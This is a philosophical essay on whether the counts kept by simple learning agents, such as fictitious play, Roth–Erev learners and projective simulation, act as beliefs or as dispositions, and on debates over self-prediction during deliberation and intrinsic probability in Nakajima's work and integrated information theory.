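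Chen and colleagues trained two simulated mice in a maze with four end points, for eight trials a day over 32 simulated days. For one mouse, the reward could be at any of the four ends, and it never formed a strong habit. For the other, the reward was always at one of the two ends on the left, and that mouse came to strongly favour the plans that led there. Specialising generally worked better, but only while the rewards stayed on the left.

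### Fictitious play

The mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to calculate solutions to games, and economists later took it up as a model of how players learn. Each player counts only the opponent's moves, adding 1 after each round to the count for the move just made. The player divides each count by the total, treats the results as the probabilities of the opponent's next move, and plays whatever does best against that forecast.

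The lever agent nearly follows fictitious play, if we treat each lever as an opponent with two moves, paying and not paying. It departs from this only on the one press in ten when it picks the lever with the worse record.

An agent that forecasts from totals assumes that the order of its opponent's moves is irrelevant, which is a poor assumption if the opponent is learning too. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both win a point if their choices differ. Each starts with pseudo-counts of 1 for A and 1.5 for B for the other's moves. Each expects B with probability 0.6 and plays A, so neither scores. The counts are now 2 and 1.5, so each expects A with probability 0.57 and plays B, and again neither scores. They keep switching together and never score, while two players tossing coins would score half the time.

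Each player's forecast in this game approaches 0.5, which is how often the opponent plays each move. But the forecast leaves out the alternation, which a player would need to know to predict the next move. Fictitious play does much better in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' frequencies converge to optimal strategies in such games.

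### Roth–Erev reinforcement

The economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published their learning rule in 1995 to describe how people behave in laboratory games. Each action has a weight, which starts at some positive number. When the player takes an action, the payoff goes onto that action's weight:

q′ₐ = qₐ + payoff, and the probability of choosing a is qₐ / Σq.

The player doesn't forecast anything or compare options. If the lever agent used this rule, with starting weights of 1 and a payoff of 1 for food, its weights would now be 13 for the left lever and 2 for the right. It would press left with probability 13/15, or 0.867. The rule is very close to "relative successes", which best fitted the slime moulds in Reid and colleagues' experiment.

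The weights leave out failures, so 12 successes in 20 presses give the same weight as 12 in 12, and nobody could work out from the weights how often a lever gives food. The weights also depend on the size of the reward, which an estimate of the chance of food would not. If food were worth 10 instead of 1, the same history would give weights of 121 and 11, and the agent would press left with probability 0.917.

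Both levers succeed half the time, but each success makes the agent more likely to press the same lever again. The counts therefore behave like Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportions in the urn settle at a limit that depends on chance. Starting from counts of 13 and 2, the limiting probability of pressing left has a mean of 0.867 and a standard deviation of 0.085. So the agent will most likely favour the left lever permanently, even though it is no better than the right. If one lever were better, the agent would eventually press it almost every time.

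### Projective simulation

The physicists Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas introduced this design in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*. The agent's memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of remembered or invented percepts and actions. A percept activates its own clip, that clip activates another at random, and so on until the chain reaches an action, which the agent performs.

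Each link between clips has a weight that typically starts at 1. The probability of following a link is its weight divided by the total weight of the links that leave the same clip. When an action earns a reward, the agent adds the size of the reward, usually 1, to the weight of the link that led to the action. After every step, each weight moves back towards 1 by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1. This makes the weight a fading count of rewards plus a pseudo-count of 1 that never fades. In the simplest version, where percepts lead straight to actions and nothing fades, the agent follows the Roth–Erev rule with a separate set of weights for each percept.

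Briegel and De las Cuevas tested the design on the invasion game. An attacker and a defender face each other at a door in a long wall. The attacker shows an arrow, disappears, and reappears at the next door to the left or right. The defender has to get there first, but at first it doesn't know what the arrows mean. A defender that moved at random would block half the attacks. The learning agent's success rate rose towards 100% if its weights didn't fade, and towards a lower limit if they did. After 250 rounds the attacker swapped the meanings of the arrows, and the agents whose weights faded faster adapted sooner.

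In a more elaborate version, each link has a tag that shows whether it led to a reward last time. If the chosen link has no such tag, the agent returns to the percept and tries again, up to R attempts in all. If the correct link has probability p and the tags are right, the agent acts correctly with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R.

The paper distinguishes the external view of an agent (its policy) from the internal description (the memory behind the policy), and this distinction matters for predicting how the agent will learn. An agent with weights of 3 and 1 and two attempts has a p of 0.75 and acts correctly with probability 0.9375. Another agent with weights of 15 and 1 and a single attempt has the same policy. After one more reward, the first agent's probability of acting correctly rises to 0.96 and the second's only to 0.941. An observer who had seen only their current policies could not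 have predicted this difference.

Weights can also connect one percept to another. When agents trained on red arrows met blue ones, those with links between arrows of the same shape learned the new colour faster, because a blue arrow could lead them to recall a red one. If these links were too strong, the agent kept going back and forth between red and blue, and its performance dropped sharply when it had a deadline. Such a weight sets how likely the agent is to recall something, which is neither a forecast nor, in itself, a tendency to act.

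Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, stresses that the model contains no representation of reasons or intentions. He still thinks such an agent can have rudimentary control over what it does, because it gains control by learning as its designers give it up. If Räz is right, a tendency can belong to an agent without being one of its beliefs.

### The same press in two designs

Here is how one more press affects two versions of the lever agent. The forecasting agent is the familiar one, which makes its estimates using Laplace's rule. The reinforcement agent uses the Roth–Erev rule.

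| Next press | Forecasting: food after left | Forecasting: food after right | Forecasting: presses left | Reinforcement: weights | Reinforcement: presses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | 0.591 | 0.286 | 0.9 | 13, 2 | 0.867 |
| Left, food | 0.609 | 0.286 | 0.9 | 14, 2 | 0.875 |
| Left, nothing | 0.565 | 0.286 | 0.9 | 13, 2 | 0.867 |
| Right, food | 0.591 | 0.375 | 0.9 | 13, 3 | 0.813 |
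| Right, nothing | 0.591 | 0.250 | 0.9 | 13, 2 | 0.867 |

Every press changes one of the forecasting agent's estimates but not what it will do. The reinforcement agent learns only from food, and its behaviour changes whenever it learns something.

The forecasting agent uses its normalised count as a belief. The count represents how things are likely to go, and the agent has to combine it with something else, such as a preference for food, before it can act. In the reinforcement agent, the normalised count is the tendency to choose, which philosophers would call a disposition. The state and transition counts of active inference and the counts of fictitious play function as beliefs, while the weights of Roth–Erev learning and the percept-to-action links of projective simulation function as dispositions.

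We can test this by changing what the agent wants. Suppose that food now makes it ill, so it prefers presses that bring nothing. The forecasting agent estimates that the right lever is less likely to bring food, so it switches to pressing right nine times in ten, without any new experience of the levers. The reinforcement agent goes on pressing left with probability 0.867, because its earlier preference for food is mixed into its weights. Psychologists run the same kind of test on rats and call it outcome devaluation.

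The invasion game shows a drawback of mixing predictions and rewards in the same weights. The projective simulation agent has to unlearn its old weights whether the attacker swaps its signals or the goal changes to letting attackers in, because in both cases the moves that used to earn rewards no longer do. A defender that forecast the attacker's moves would have to relearn after the swap, but not after the change of goal.

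One agent can have counts of both kinds, so whole agents can't be sorted this way. By this test, Chen and colleagues' simulated mice have beliefs about where the reward is, but they also have habit counts that push them towards familiar plans whatever those beliefs are. The arithmetic doesn't show which kind a count is either. The reinforcement agent's 13/15 is also the probability that Laplace's rule gives for its next rewarded press being on the left. One could use the number to forecast that, but this agent uses it only to pick a lever.

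### Does a subjective probability need imagination?

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, distinguish dispositions from subjective probabilities differently. They define an agent as an information-processing system whose model of its surroundings affects its next interactions with them. A single electron could in principle meet this definition by sorting its interactions according to its position and spin. They then relate an agent's complexity to the kind of probability it can have, in what they describe as a sketch.

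An agent that has internal feedback loops but doesn't yet use its own stored history has only dispositions. If it stores past inputs and outputs and selects among them by weight, it has "objective Bayesian" probabilities, which depend mainly on the evidence. It has subjective probabilities only when it can compose patterns it has never experienced and use them to make predictions.

This scheme puts the forecasting and reinforcement agents together in the objective Bayesian group, since both choose by weights that come from their history. So the scheme doesn't capture the difference between them that appeared when food became unwelcome. That might not matter if there were good reasons to think imagination makes probabilities subjective. Barzegar and colleagues give two reasons.

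The evidence doesn't fully determine the probabilities an agent gives to imagined patterns, but the same is true of probabilities from a simple tally. Different pseudo-counts can reverse the lever agent's ranking of the two levers on the same evidence, without the agent imagining anything. Pseudo-counts do matter more for an outcome the agent has never tried, because they supply all the counts behind the estimate, whereas Laplace's pseudo-counts supply only 2 of the 22 for the left lever. But they also supply all the counts for a lever that nobody has pressed, and giving that lever a probability of 1/2 takes no creativity.

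Their other reason is that the agent is a subject, because it assigns probabilities based on its own individual features. They write that it assigns them to "stored patterns", which agents in the objective Bayesian group also have. If individual features are enough to make a probability subjective, those agents' probabilities are subjective too.

*On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) describes how a projective simulation agent can use experience it has made up in its own memory to guide its actions. In a two-dimensional version of the invasion game, the agent had learned to move left, right, up and down before the attacker began to move diagonally, up and to the right. Moving right or up earned a reward of 1, and doing both at once earned 4, but the diagonal move wasn't among the agent's options. Once the links to "right" and "up" had both grown strong enough, the program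 created a new clip that combined the two moves, with a weight equal to the sum of the two links' weights. The agent first learned to move right or up, and over a longer period discovered the diagonal move.

Suppose the links to "right" and "up" each had a weight of 10 and the other two links each had a weight of 1. The new clip would start with a weight of 20, and the agent would try the diagonal with probability 20/42, or 0.48. The agent has never experienced this pattern, but the old weights and the designers' rule completely determine its probability, which only sets how likely the agent is to make the move. The probability looks like a disposition, both by the first of Barzegar and colleagues' reasons and by the test of changing what the agent wants. So inventing patterns isn't enough for subjective probability, and the forecasting agent suggests that it isn't necessary either.

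The claim can be read more charitably. A forecasting agent compares what would happen if it pressed left with what would happen if it pressed right, and at least one of those presses won't happen. If considering an option it doesn't take counts as imagining a pattern, the claim comes much closer to the distinction between forecasts and tendencies. But then the claim depends on the agent's ability to consider possibilities before it acts, whether or not they are new.

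Barzegar and colleagues also discuss a spam filter that applies Bayes' rule to the frequencies of words in past messages, and they deny that it has any degrees of belief. This case is awkward for the distinction between forecasts and tendencies because the filter's counts are still inputs to a decision. If its owner becomes more worried about losing real mail and raises the threshold for deletion, the filter deletes fewer messages without recounting any words. It passes the same test as the forecasting agent, so anyone who thinks that a spam filter has no beliefs needs a further condition for belief. Imagination doesn't seem to be that condition, because a filter that made up new messages and scored them would still be a spam filter.

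## Whether counts of one's own actions are probabilities for oneself

The habit counts of Chen and colleagues' simulated mice record what each mouse did, whether or not it found a reward. An agent could choose its actions using only counts of this kind. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for the left lever and 1 for the right. It presses each lever with a probability equal to that lever's share of the total count, then adds 1 to the count for the lever it pressed. It does this whether or not the press produces food, whereas in Roth–Erev learning only rewarded presses add to the counts.

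### An agent that copies its own past

This agent is a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour. It presses left first with probability 1/2. Its counts are then 2 and 1, so it presses left again with probability 2/3. Now they are 3 and 1, so it presses right with probability 1/4. The probability that it begins with left, left, right is therefore 1/12.

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

Compare an agent that keeps no counts. It presses left with a fixed probability p on every turn, like a biased coin, and its maker picked p at random from the whole range between 0 and 1. For a modeller who doesn't know p, the probability of the same three presses is

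∫₀¹ p² (1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

The two agents agree on every other sequence too. If a sequence has a left presses and b right presses, the copying agent's fractions have the numerators 1 to a and 1 to b in some order, and the denominators 2 to a + b + 1. Their product is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, the same value that Laplace's integral gives for the coin. (De Finetti's theorem implies that there must be some mixture of coins that matches the copying agent, because the order of its presses doesn't affect the product.)

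So a modeller who sees only the actions can't tell which kind of agent she is watching. If she starts out 50% confident that it copies its past, she will still be 50% confident after a million presses. Watching more agents won't help, as long as each coin agent has its own randomly chosen bias. After left, left, right, she gives 3/5 to another left press whichever kind it is. That is the actual chance if the agent copies its past, but for a coin agent the chance is its bias p, and 3/5 is only her estimate of p.

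She could tell them apart by interfering. If she guided the agent's first five presses to the left lever, a copying agent that counted them would press left next with probability 6/7. Coin agents treated the same way would still press left half the time on average.

The copying agent's share of left presses settles in the long run at a value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After 100 presses, every total from 0 to 100 left presses is equally likely. Early accidents have a lasting effect. If the first press is left, left has a 3/4 chance of holding the majority in the long run. Two identical agents in identical boxes could end up pressing left 10% and 80% of the time. Nothing about the levers explains these shares, though a modeller might well describe them as stable preferences.

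### Why an act is not evidence for the agent that chose it

Suppose an agent is trying to learn about its box and considers two hypotheses, A and B, equally likely. If A is true, the best policy is to press left with probability 0.9, and if B is true, with probability 0.1. The agent follows each policy in proportion to its credence in the corresponding hypothesis, so it presses left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

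Suppose it presses left. If it treats the press like a percept, Bayes' rule raises its credence in A to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. But it has learned nothing about the box, because the press was a random result of its own uncertainty. It will now press left with probability 0.82, and another left press would raise its credence in A to 0.988. If it keeps acting without receiving any percepts, it will become practically certain of either A or B, with a 50% chance of each, regardless of which is true.

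Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, explain the error with the case of a statistician who fits a model to data and uses it to generate simulated data. She would never feed the simulated data back into the model as new observations, because they only reflect what the model already contains. But if the source of the original data then responds to her simulated data, she can learn from the response only by taking into account what it was a response to. She therefore uses the simulated data as a condition for interpreting the response, but not as evidence.

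The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics for this distinction. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts the variable's link to its usual causes. Seeing a barometer fall is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down yourself is not. Ortega and Braun apply this to an agent's own acts. After t interactions, the weight of hypothesis m is

v_m ∝ P(m) × Π P(o_τ | m, earlier history, a_τ),

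where the product runs over the observations o₁ to o_t, and a_τ is the act that came just before o_τ. The formula contains no factor for how probable the act was under m. The agent then chooses its next act by mixing the policies for all the hypotheses, using these weights.

Suppose that a left press brings food with probability 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. The agent's credence in A would change as follows:

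| | Act treated as evidence | Act treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the press | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After pressing left | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Then, if food comes | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Then, if no food comes | 0.72 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the agent that learns from its own act still favours A, although its only observation points to B.

On one reading, the copying agent makes the same mistake. An agent could have a hypothesis for every p, each stating that the best policy is to press left with probability p. If it starts by considering them all equally likely and treats each of its presses as evidence, its probability of pressing left follows Laplace's rule, as the copying agent's does. If it treated its presses as interventions instead, its probability would stay at 1/2 until a percept gave it some reason to change. This is a criticism only if the counts are supposed to be beliefs about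 what is best, because a mere habit involves no inference that could be wrong.

Ortega and Braun (2008) derive their rule from a design problem in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. A designer has an expert policy for each possible environment but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. She wants the agent to deviate as little as possible, on average, from the expert for the actual environment. She measures the deviation by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode what happens with a code based on the wrong probabilities. For an agent that only observes, the solution is ordinary Bayesian updating. For an agent that also acts, the solution is the same except that it treats its past acts as interventions. Under conditions that Ortega and Braun call mild, the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert.

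*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends the rule from a list of hypotheses to all computable processes that could generate a whole history of acts and observations, giving more initial weight to those with shorter descriptions. Adding an act to the history still leaves every weight unchanged. At each turn, the agent's target is the act that the world would have produced in the agent's place. The world sometimes reveals this act and sometimes leaves the agent to supply it. The main result is that if the target is computable, the total expected divergence between the agent's acts and the target is finite, so large deviations can occur only finitely often.

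An agent's record of its acts is still useful. The lever agent's 12 successes on the left mean little unless the agent also knows that it pressed left 20 times. But the rule excludes treating the 20 presses themselves as a sign that the left lever is good, however long ago they took place.

For an observer, the same press can be evidence. As Ortega points out, a demonstrator's acts are observations for the learner who watches. If the modeller thinks the agent knows which hypothesis is true, she can reasonably raise her credence in A from 0.5 to 0.9 when it presses left. She shouldn't if she thinks it was as uncertain as she was. The philosopher Frank Ramsey allowed that our acts could be signs of the past to other people, or "to ourselves in the future", though not to us as we choose. Suppose the lever agent lost its food tallies but kept its totals of 20 left presses and 5 right. If it knew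 its rule, it could infer that the left lever had probably had the better record for most of that time. An agent with its memory intact doesn't need this inference, because it still has the percepts that led to those presses.

### Bets on one's own choice

An act can have a probability beforehand even if it is not evidence about the world. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) describes agents that are uncertain about their own policy as well as their environment. But some philosophers deny that an agent can have a credence about an act while deciding whether to perform it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

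*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent that is choosing can't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it can't give them probabilities at all. The copying agent doesn't weigh its options, so neither thesis applies to it. If the original lever agent instead weighs up the two records before each press, and knows that it usually picks the better one, only the strong thesis rules out its having a credence of 0.9 that it will press left.

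Wolfgang Spohn uses bets to argue against credences about one's own acts. If a credence is the rate at which an agent will bet, the agent's willingness to bet should depend on the ratio of the price to the prize. When the agent bets on its own acts, its willingness depends on the net gain instead. In Rabinowicz's example, an agent slightly prefers another option to A but would do A for a gain of more than 4. It would pay 10 for a bet that returns 15 if it does A, because it could then do A and gain 5. It would refuse to pay 4 for a bet that returns 6, because a gain of 2 is too small to make it do A. The ratio is 2/3 both times, so the agent has no betting rate for A.

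As Rabinowicz objects, this assumes that the agent is certain to do A once it has placed the bet. If it can work out which option is rational, that certainty conflicts with the weak thesis. He suggests a repair that needs only probabilities, on which the offer of a bet gives the agent a new reason to do A and so changes the probability that the bet was supposed to measure. But a bet on something the agent will do next week also gives it a reason to do it, so the repaired argument goes too far and rules out credences about all one's future acts.

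We can keep a bet from influencing a future act by imagining that the agent forgets the bet as soon as it has placed it. If the agent chooses the act and the bet at the same moment, it has no time to forget. Rabinowicz accepts that there are no ordinary betting rates for present options, but he takes this as a reason to stop identifying credences with betting rates. Hájek (2016) agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. It doesn't follow that he has no credence now.

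Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change the agent's motives. The agent agrees to a price with no idea whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it, so it gains no reason to press either lever. An agent that judges such offers by their worst expected result should agree only if the price, as a fraction of the prize, equals its credence. With a credence of 0.9 in pressing left, it would agree to 0.9 units for a prize of 1. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, so the bet helps more to show that the credence makes sense than to measure it.

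None of this affects counts of past acts, because a bet can't change what the agent has already done. If someone picks one of the lever agent's 25 presses at random, the agent can bet at a rate of 0.8 that it was a left press.

### If the agent expects to choose rationally

Levi has a different argument. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and somebody offers it a bet on A. It can take the bet and do A, so it seems it should accept even if the price equals the prize. Its betting rate for A is then 1, and its rate for B is 0. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007), like Levi's earlier work, holds that an option must be a serious possibility for the agent choosing. If B has probability 0, it is no longer an option, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi wants those principles to be able to rule out something the agent could do, so he gives up the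 agent's probabilities for its own options.

Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together is different from being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he might not change lanes. Similarly, the agent may be willing to do A and bet on it, but if it might still do B, it may be unwilling to place a bet that can only lose money.

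Hájek adds that a rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally, and that even if it were, it might not yet have worked out which option is best. The lever agent illustrates the first point. It knows that it doesn't choose the lever with the better record on one press in ten, so its credence stays at 0.9 and the right lever remains a serious possibility.

Levi's ban covers more than the act itself. It extends to anything whose probability depends on the act, such as whether the agent will get food on this turn. Under Laplace's rule, the lever agent gives food a probability of 0.591 if it presses left and 0.286 if it presses right. If it also had an overall credence of 0.560 that it would get food, we could work out its credence in pressing left:

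(0.560 − 0.286) / (0.591 − 0.286) ≈ 0.9.

If the agent is not allowed to have that credence, it is not allowed to have the 0.560 either. But it can keep the 0.591 and the 0.286, because the strong thesis does not rule out conditional probabilities, and the agent needs only these two figures to compare the levers.

That is close to another of Spohn's arguments, that probabilities of acts have no role in decisions because the agent chooses the act it likes best. He is right about the lever agent. Its 0.9 results from how it chooses, and it doesn't use that figure when it compares the two records. But it doesn't follow that the agent can't have the credence, because an agent can have opinions it doesn't use.

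Such credences also have some uses. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could save effort by giving less thought to unattractive options that it is unlikely to choose. The credences can also affect the choice. Suppose that a good predictor empties the hopper behind whichever lever it expects the agent to press. As the agent becomes more confident that it will press left, it should expect less food there, so it starts to lean towards right, which makes left look better again. Brian Skyrms models deliberation in general this way. The agent begins with credences in its options and calculates how good each one is. It then raises its credence in the options that are better than the average, weighted by its current credences, and repeats these steps, typically until one option has a probability close to 1.

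Spohn's argument is much weaker for acts further in the future. An agent deciding whether to buy a month's supply of food, for example, could use a forecast of how often it will press each lever.

### Evidence about one's own choice

The arguments so far would apply whatever the agent had counted. Huw Price's argument bears directly on the counts, because he denies that an agent, from its own point of view, has any evidence about what it will choose. Hájek replies that it usually has plenty, including its choices in similar situations. It may also have evidence that observers lack, such as a slight inclination towards red wine that it notices before deciding.

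The lever agent's 20 left presses in 25 are the kind of evidence Hájek has in mind, but they are easily superseded. If the agent knows its own rule, it should expect to press left with probability 0.9, whatever share of its past presses were left. Once it decides to press left, even the 0.9 is out of date. Hájek follows James Joyce, another critic of the thesis, in holding that the agent's volition generates its own evidence and makes the earlier evidence irrelevant. Price also thinks the agent has a special authority that overrides predictions from its record, but he takes this as a reason against the agent having the credence. Hájek responds that special authority about a proposition is a reason to have a credence in it, and that if anyone should lack one, it is the onlookers rather than the agent.

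Hájek seems to have the stronger argument about the period when the agent is undecided. A tally doesn't stop being evidence because its owner has begun to deliberate. If the agent had a credence of 0.9 this morning, it would be odd for that credence to vanish when the agent starts to think about the levers and reappear when it finishes, since the agent has received no evidence that would justify either change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, find such a gap unremarkable while an agent is updating its credences. That may fairly describe a mind in the middle of a calculation, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the agent would be irrational to have the credence.

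Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words. The thesis is true if we define credences by betting behaviour, as Ramsey did, but false under a simple extension of his model. They think Joyce's disagreement with the thesis comes down to how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief", and that he and its defenders agree more than they appear to. If "belief" includes the state of having decided, a deliberating agent has beliefs about its act, but if a belief has to be a response to evidence, what the agent forms by deciding is not a belief.

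*Prediction and Decision* (2026) holds that a decision gives people a view of their future based on their reasons for acting, not on evidence about what is likely. The lever agent could conclude "I will press left" from its 20 left presses or from the left lever's better record, but only the lever's record explains why it should press left. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, accordingly describes the thesis as a ban on taking predictions of one's choice into account while deliberating. This would allow an agent to keep its tally and even to have a credence of 0.9, as long as it didn't treat the tally as a reason to press left. The copying agent's behaviour fails that condition, since only its past presses determine its next one.

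According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a free agent's choice may not always be predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation and no randomness in how it decides. This is a separate claim about prediction by anyone, including an outside observer. An observer who can't be sure of an agent's choice can still assign it a probability.

### Forecasts of later acts

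*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who predicts that he will gamble away a windfall. He agrees that there are better uses for the money, but says that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he seems wrong to treat the matter as something to speculate about when it is his to decide. The prediction would be useful if he made it before the money arrived, because he could arrange for someone else to look after the money.

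Levi accepts forecasts like that, saying that agents can predict their own later choices in the same way as other people's. However, his ban also covers later acts whose probability depends on the present one. In Hájek's example, someone is choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight and believes that he will choose the same next Tuesday. If he is not allowed a credence about tonight's choice, the ban extends to Tuesday's as well.

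For the copying agent, this problem affects every later press. Before it starts, the probability that its thousandth press will be left is 2/3 if the first is left and 1/3 if the first is right. An overall credence of 1/2 that the thousandth press will be left would therefore imply a credence of 1/2 that the first will be. If this agent could deliberate about its first press, the strong thesis would leave it with no overall credence about any of its presses. It could still have the two conditional forecasts, from which it could work out how much its first press matters. By the hundredth press, with counts of 51 and 50, one more left press would raise the probability that each later press is left by only about half a percentage point.

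## What "intrinsic" means in formal theories of probability and information

The lever agent's 0.6 is its own in the sense that the agent can work it out from its tally without knowing how the lever delivers food. Several formal theories also distinguish between views from inside and outside a system, and call the inside view "internal" or "intrinsic". But the system often can't work out the probabilities that go with that view. In integrated information theory, those probabilities aren't about food or anything else outside the system.

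### Probabilities of what happens to you

*Unification of Epistemic and Ontic Concepts of Information, Probability, and Entropy* (Nakajima, 2019) describes a deterministic world made up entirely of "cognizers". A cognizer is anything whose next state depends on the states of other things, so people, bacteria, coins and molecules are all cognizers.

This world has three kinds of observer. The meta-observer, who builds the model, stands outside the world and can distinguish all its states, but is unaffected by what happens in it. An external observer belongs to the world but not to the system it is watching. An internal observer is part of the system and interacts with the rest of it. Distance doesn't determine whether an observer is internal or external. When you talk to someone, you are an internal observer of the system the two of you form.

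Nakajima's main example is a coin that somebody tosses again and again while somebody else watches. The tosser is an internal observer and the watcher an external one. For each of them, the probability of heads can mean two things:

| | Under one particular cognition | Over all cognitions |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher (external) | Share of heads among tosses that looked a certain way at the start | Share of heads among all the tosses watched |
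| Tosser (internal) | Share of heads among tosses made in a certain way | Share of heads among all the tosses made |

The figures in the middle column depend on how finely the observer can tell situations apart. Suppose that ten starting states are the same to the tosser and three of them lead to heads. The probability of heads after that kind of toss is 3/10. If the tosser begins to respond differently to those three states, the probability of heads after the new response is 1. The tosser's probability also depends partly on the tosser, because a skilled tosser can get more heads than tails by handling the coin in a particular way.

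Now let the watcher be Laplace's demon, which sees the exact starting state and knows all the laws. Given what it has seen, the probability of heads on any toss is 1 or 0. Over all tosses it is still about 1/2, because about half the starting states lead to heads:

1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

In general, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities under each cognition, weighted by how often each cognition occurs. For the lever agent's record, that gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, where the weights (0.8 for left and 0.2 for right) come from the agent's own choices. Nakajima wants a separate category for internal observers because their actions can affect the overall probability in this way. A bacterium that swims away from predators changes how often it meets them, but an ecologist who only watches does not.

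Nakajima calls the probability under a particular cognition a degree of certainty, but it is not a credence. He considers an observer whose perception of a coin toss has the content "the coin will come up heads", although the coin always lands tails afterwards. In his scheme, the probability of tails under that perception is 1, and the result is completely certain, even though the observer presumably expects heads.

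An internal probability also does not require memory. The coin, the table and the molecules in the air count as internal observers, though Nakajima accepts that they have too little memory to be observers in the ordinary sense. He treats degrees of belief separately, as mental states that help determine a person's actions and that only humans and similar organisms can have.

Interfering with the lever agent shows the difference. Erasing its tally would not affect the internal probability of food after a left press, since that depends on what follows such presses. Secretly rebuilding the lever would affect it, even if the agent never noticed. A credence based on the tally should change when the tally is erased, but not when the lever is rebuilt without the agent noticing.

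*Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* (Nakajima, 2024) comes closer to the agent's own standpoint. A player draws a ball from a box that holds two orange, three red and five blue balls, looks at it and puts it back. If the box is opaque, the player's probability of drawing red is 3/10. If the box is transparent and the player likes red, the probability is 1. If the wall is pink and half-transparent, the player sometimes mistakes another colour for red, and the probability lies in between. A demon watching the opaque box would know the colour of each ball in advance, but it would still see the player draw red three times in ten.

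In the last experiment, unlike the earlier ones, we don't know what is in the box. We have only the player's sequence of percepts, which might even come from a dream. Nakajima says we can still give the probability of red, which is the number of percepts of a red ball divided by the number of percepts of a ball.

For the lever agent, these two ways of setting up the problem give different internal probabilities of food after a left press. If we describe the box, as in the earlier experiments, the probability is 0.5, and the frequency in the agent's record tends towards it. If we have only the agent's percepts, the probability is 12/20, or 0.6.

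The percept version gives the same figure as the agent's count store but doesn't require one. A player who forgets every draw immediately has had the same percepts as one who remembers them all, and so has the same relative frequency of red. To turn that frequency into a credence, the player would have to keep some trace of the draws and use it to form an expectation.

### Intrinsic information in integrated information theory

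Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators have developed since 2004. It begins with the idea that an experience exists for whoever has it, and concludes that the physical basis of consciousness must have causal power over itself. In the theory's fourth version, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, measure how much power a system in state s has to bring about its own next state s′:

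ii(s, s′) = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p(s′)].

The term p(s′ | s) is the probability that the system goes to s′ if someone puts it in state s. This is an interventional probability in Pearl's sense, not a record of what usually follows s. Averaging these probabilities over every state someone could put the system in, with equal weight for each, gives p(s′). The logarithm measures how far being in s raises the probability of s′ above that average. The factor in front reduces the result if s′ is still unlikely.

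Take a switch that tends to stay on. If it is on now, it will be on at the next step with probability 0.9, and if it is off, with probability 0.5. The equal-weight average is 0.7, so a switch that is on has

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) = 0.33

units of intrinsic information about being on next. Left to itself, however, this switch is on five-sixths of the time. If it kept a tally of its own states, it would arrive at roughly 0.83 instead of 0.7, and the formula would give only 0.10.

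Albantakis and colleagues deliberately exclude the tally. They hold that what exists for the system itself can't depend on an observer, so they conclude that one should use a uniform distribution over possible states rather than an observed one. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the uniform perturbations in an earlier version of IIT stand in for the absence of information and serve as a baseline for what the actual state reveals.

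Equal weights can depend on how one lists the states, as they did for Carnap's four objects. IIT settles the list by requiring the units and level of detail that give the most integrated information. This still doesn't make the weights the system's opinions. If the 0.7 were the switch's own expectation, no amount of experience could change it. *The Integrated Information Theory needs Attention* (2024) accordingly treats "information" here as a causal term, in contrast to its more widespread extrinsic sense.

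Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) revise the measure in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, using an example that shows what they mean by the inside view. A single unit copies its own state without error, so if it is on, it stays on. An experimenter can discover the copying rule by setting the unit to on and then to off. But if the unit is left alone in the on state, there has never been an alternative from its own perspective. The 2023 formula gives this unit 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 unit of intrinsic information. Mayner and colleagues rename that quantity "intrinsic specification" and add a second one, "intrinsic differentiation", equal to −log₂ p(s′ | s). Intrinsic information is now the smaller of the two, which is 0 for the copying unit and 0.15 for the switch.

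Even in the revised version, the probabilities come from the table that the experimenter would fill in by setting and resetting the unit, and the unit has no access to that table. In IIT, "intrinsic" limits the relevant causal facts to those about the system's effects on itself, whether or not the system can know them.

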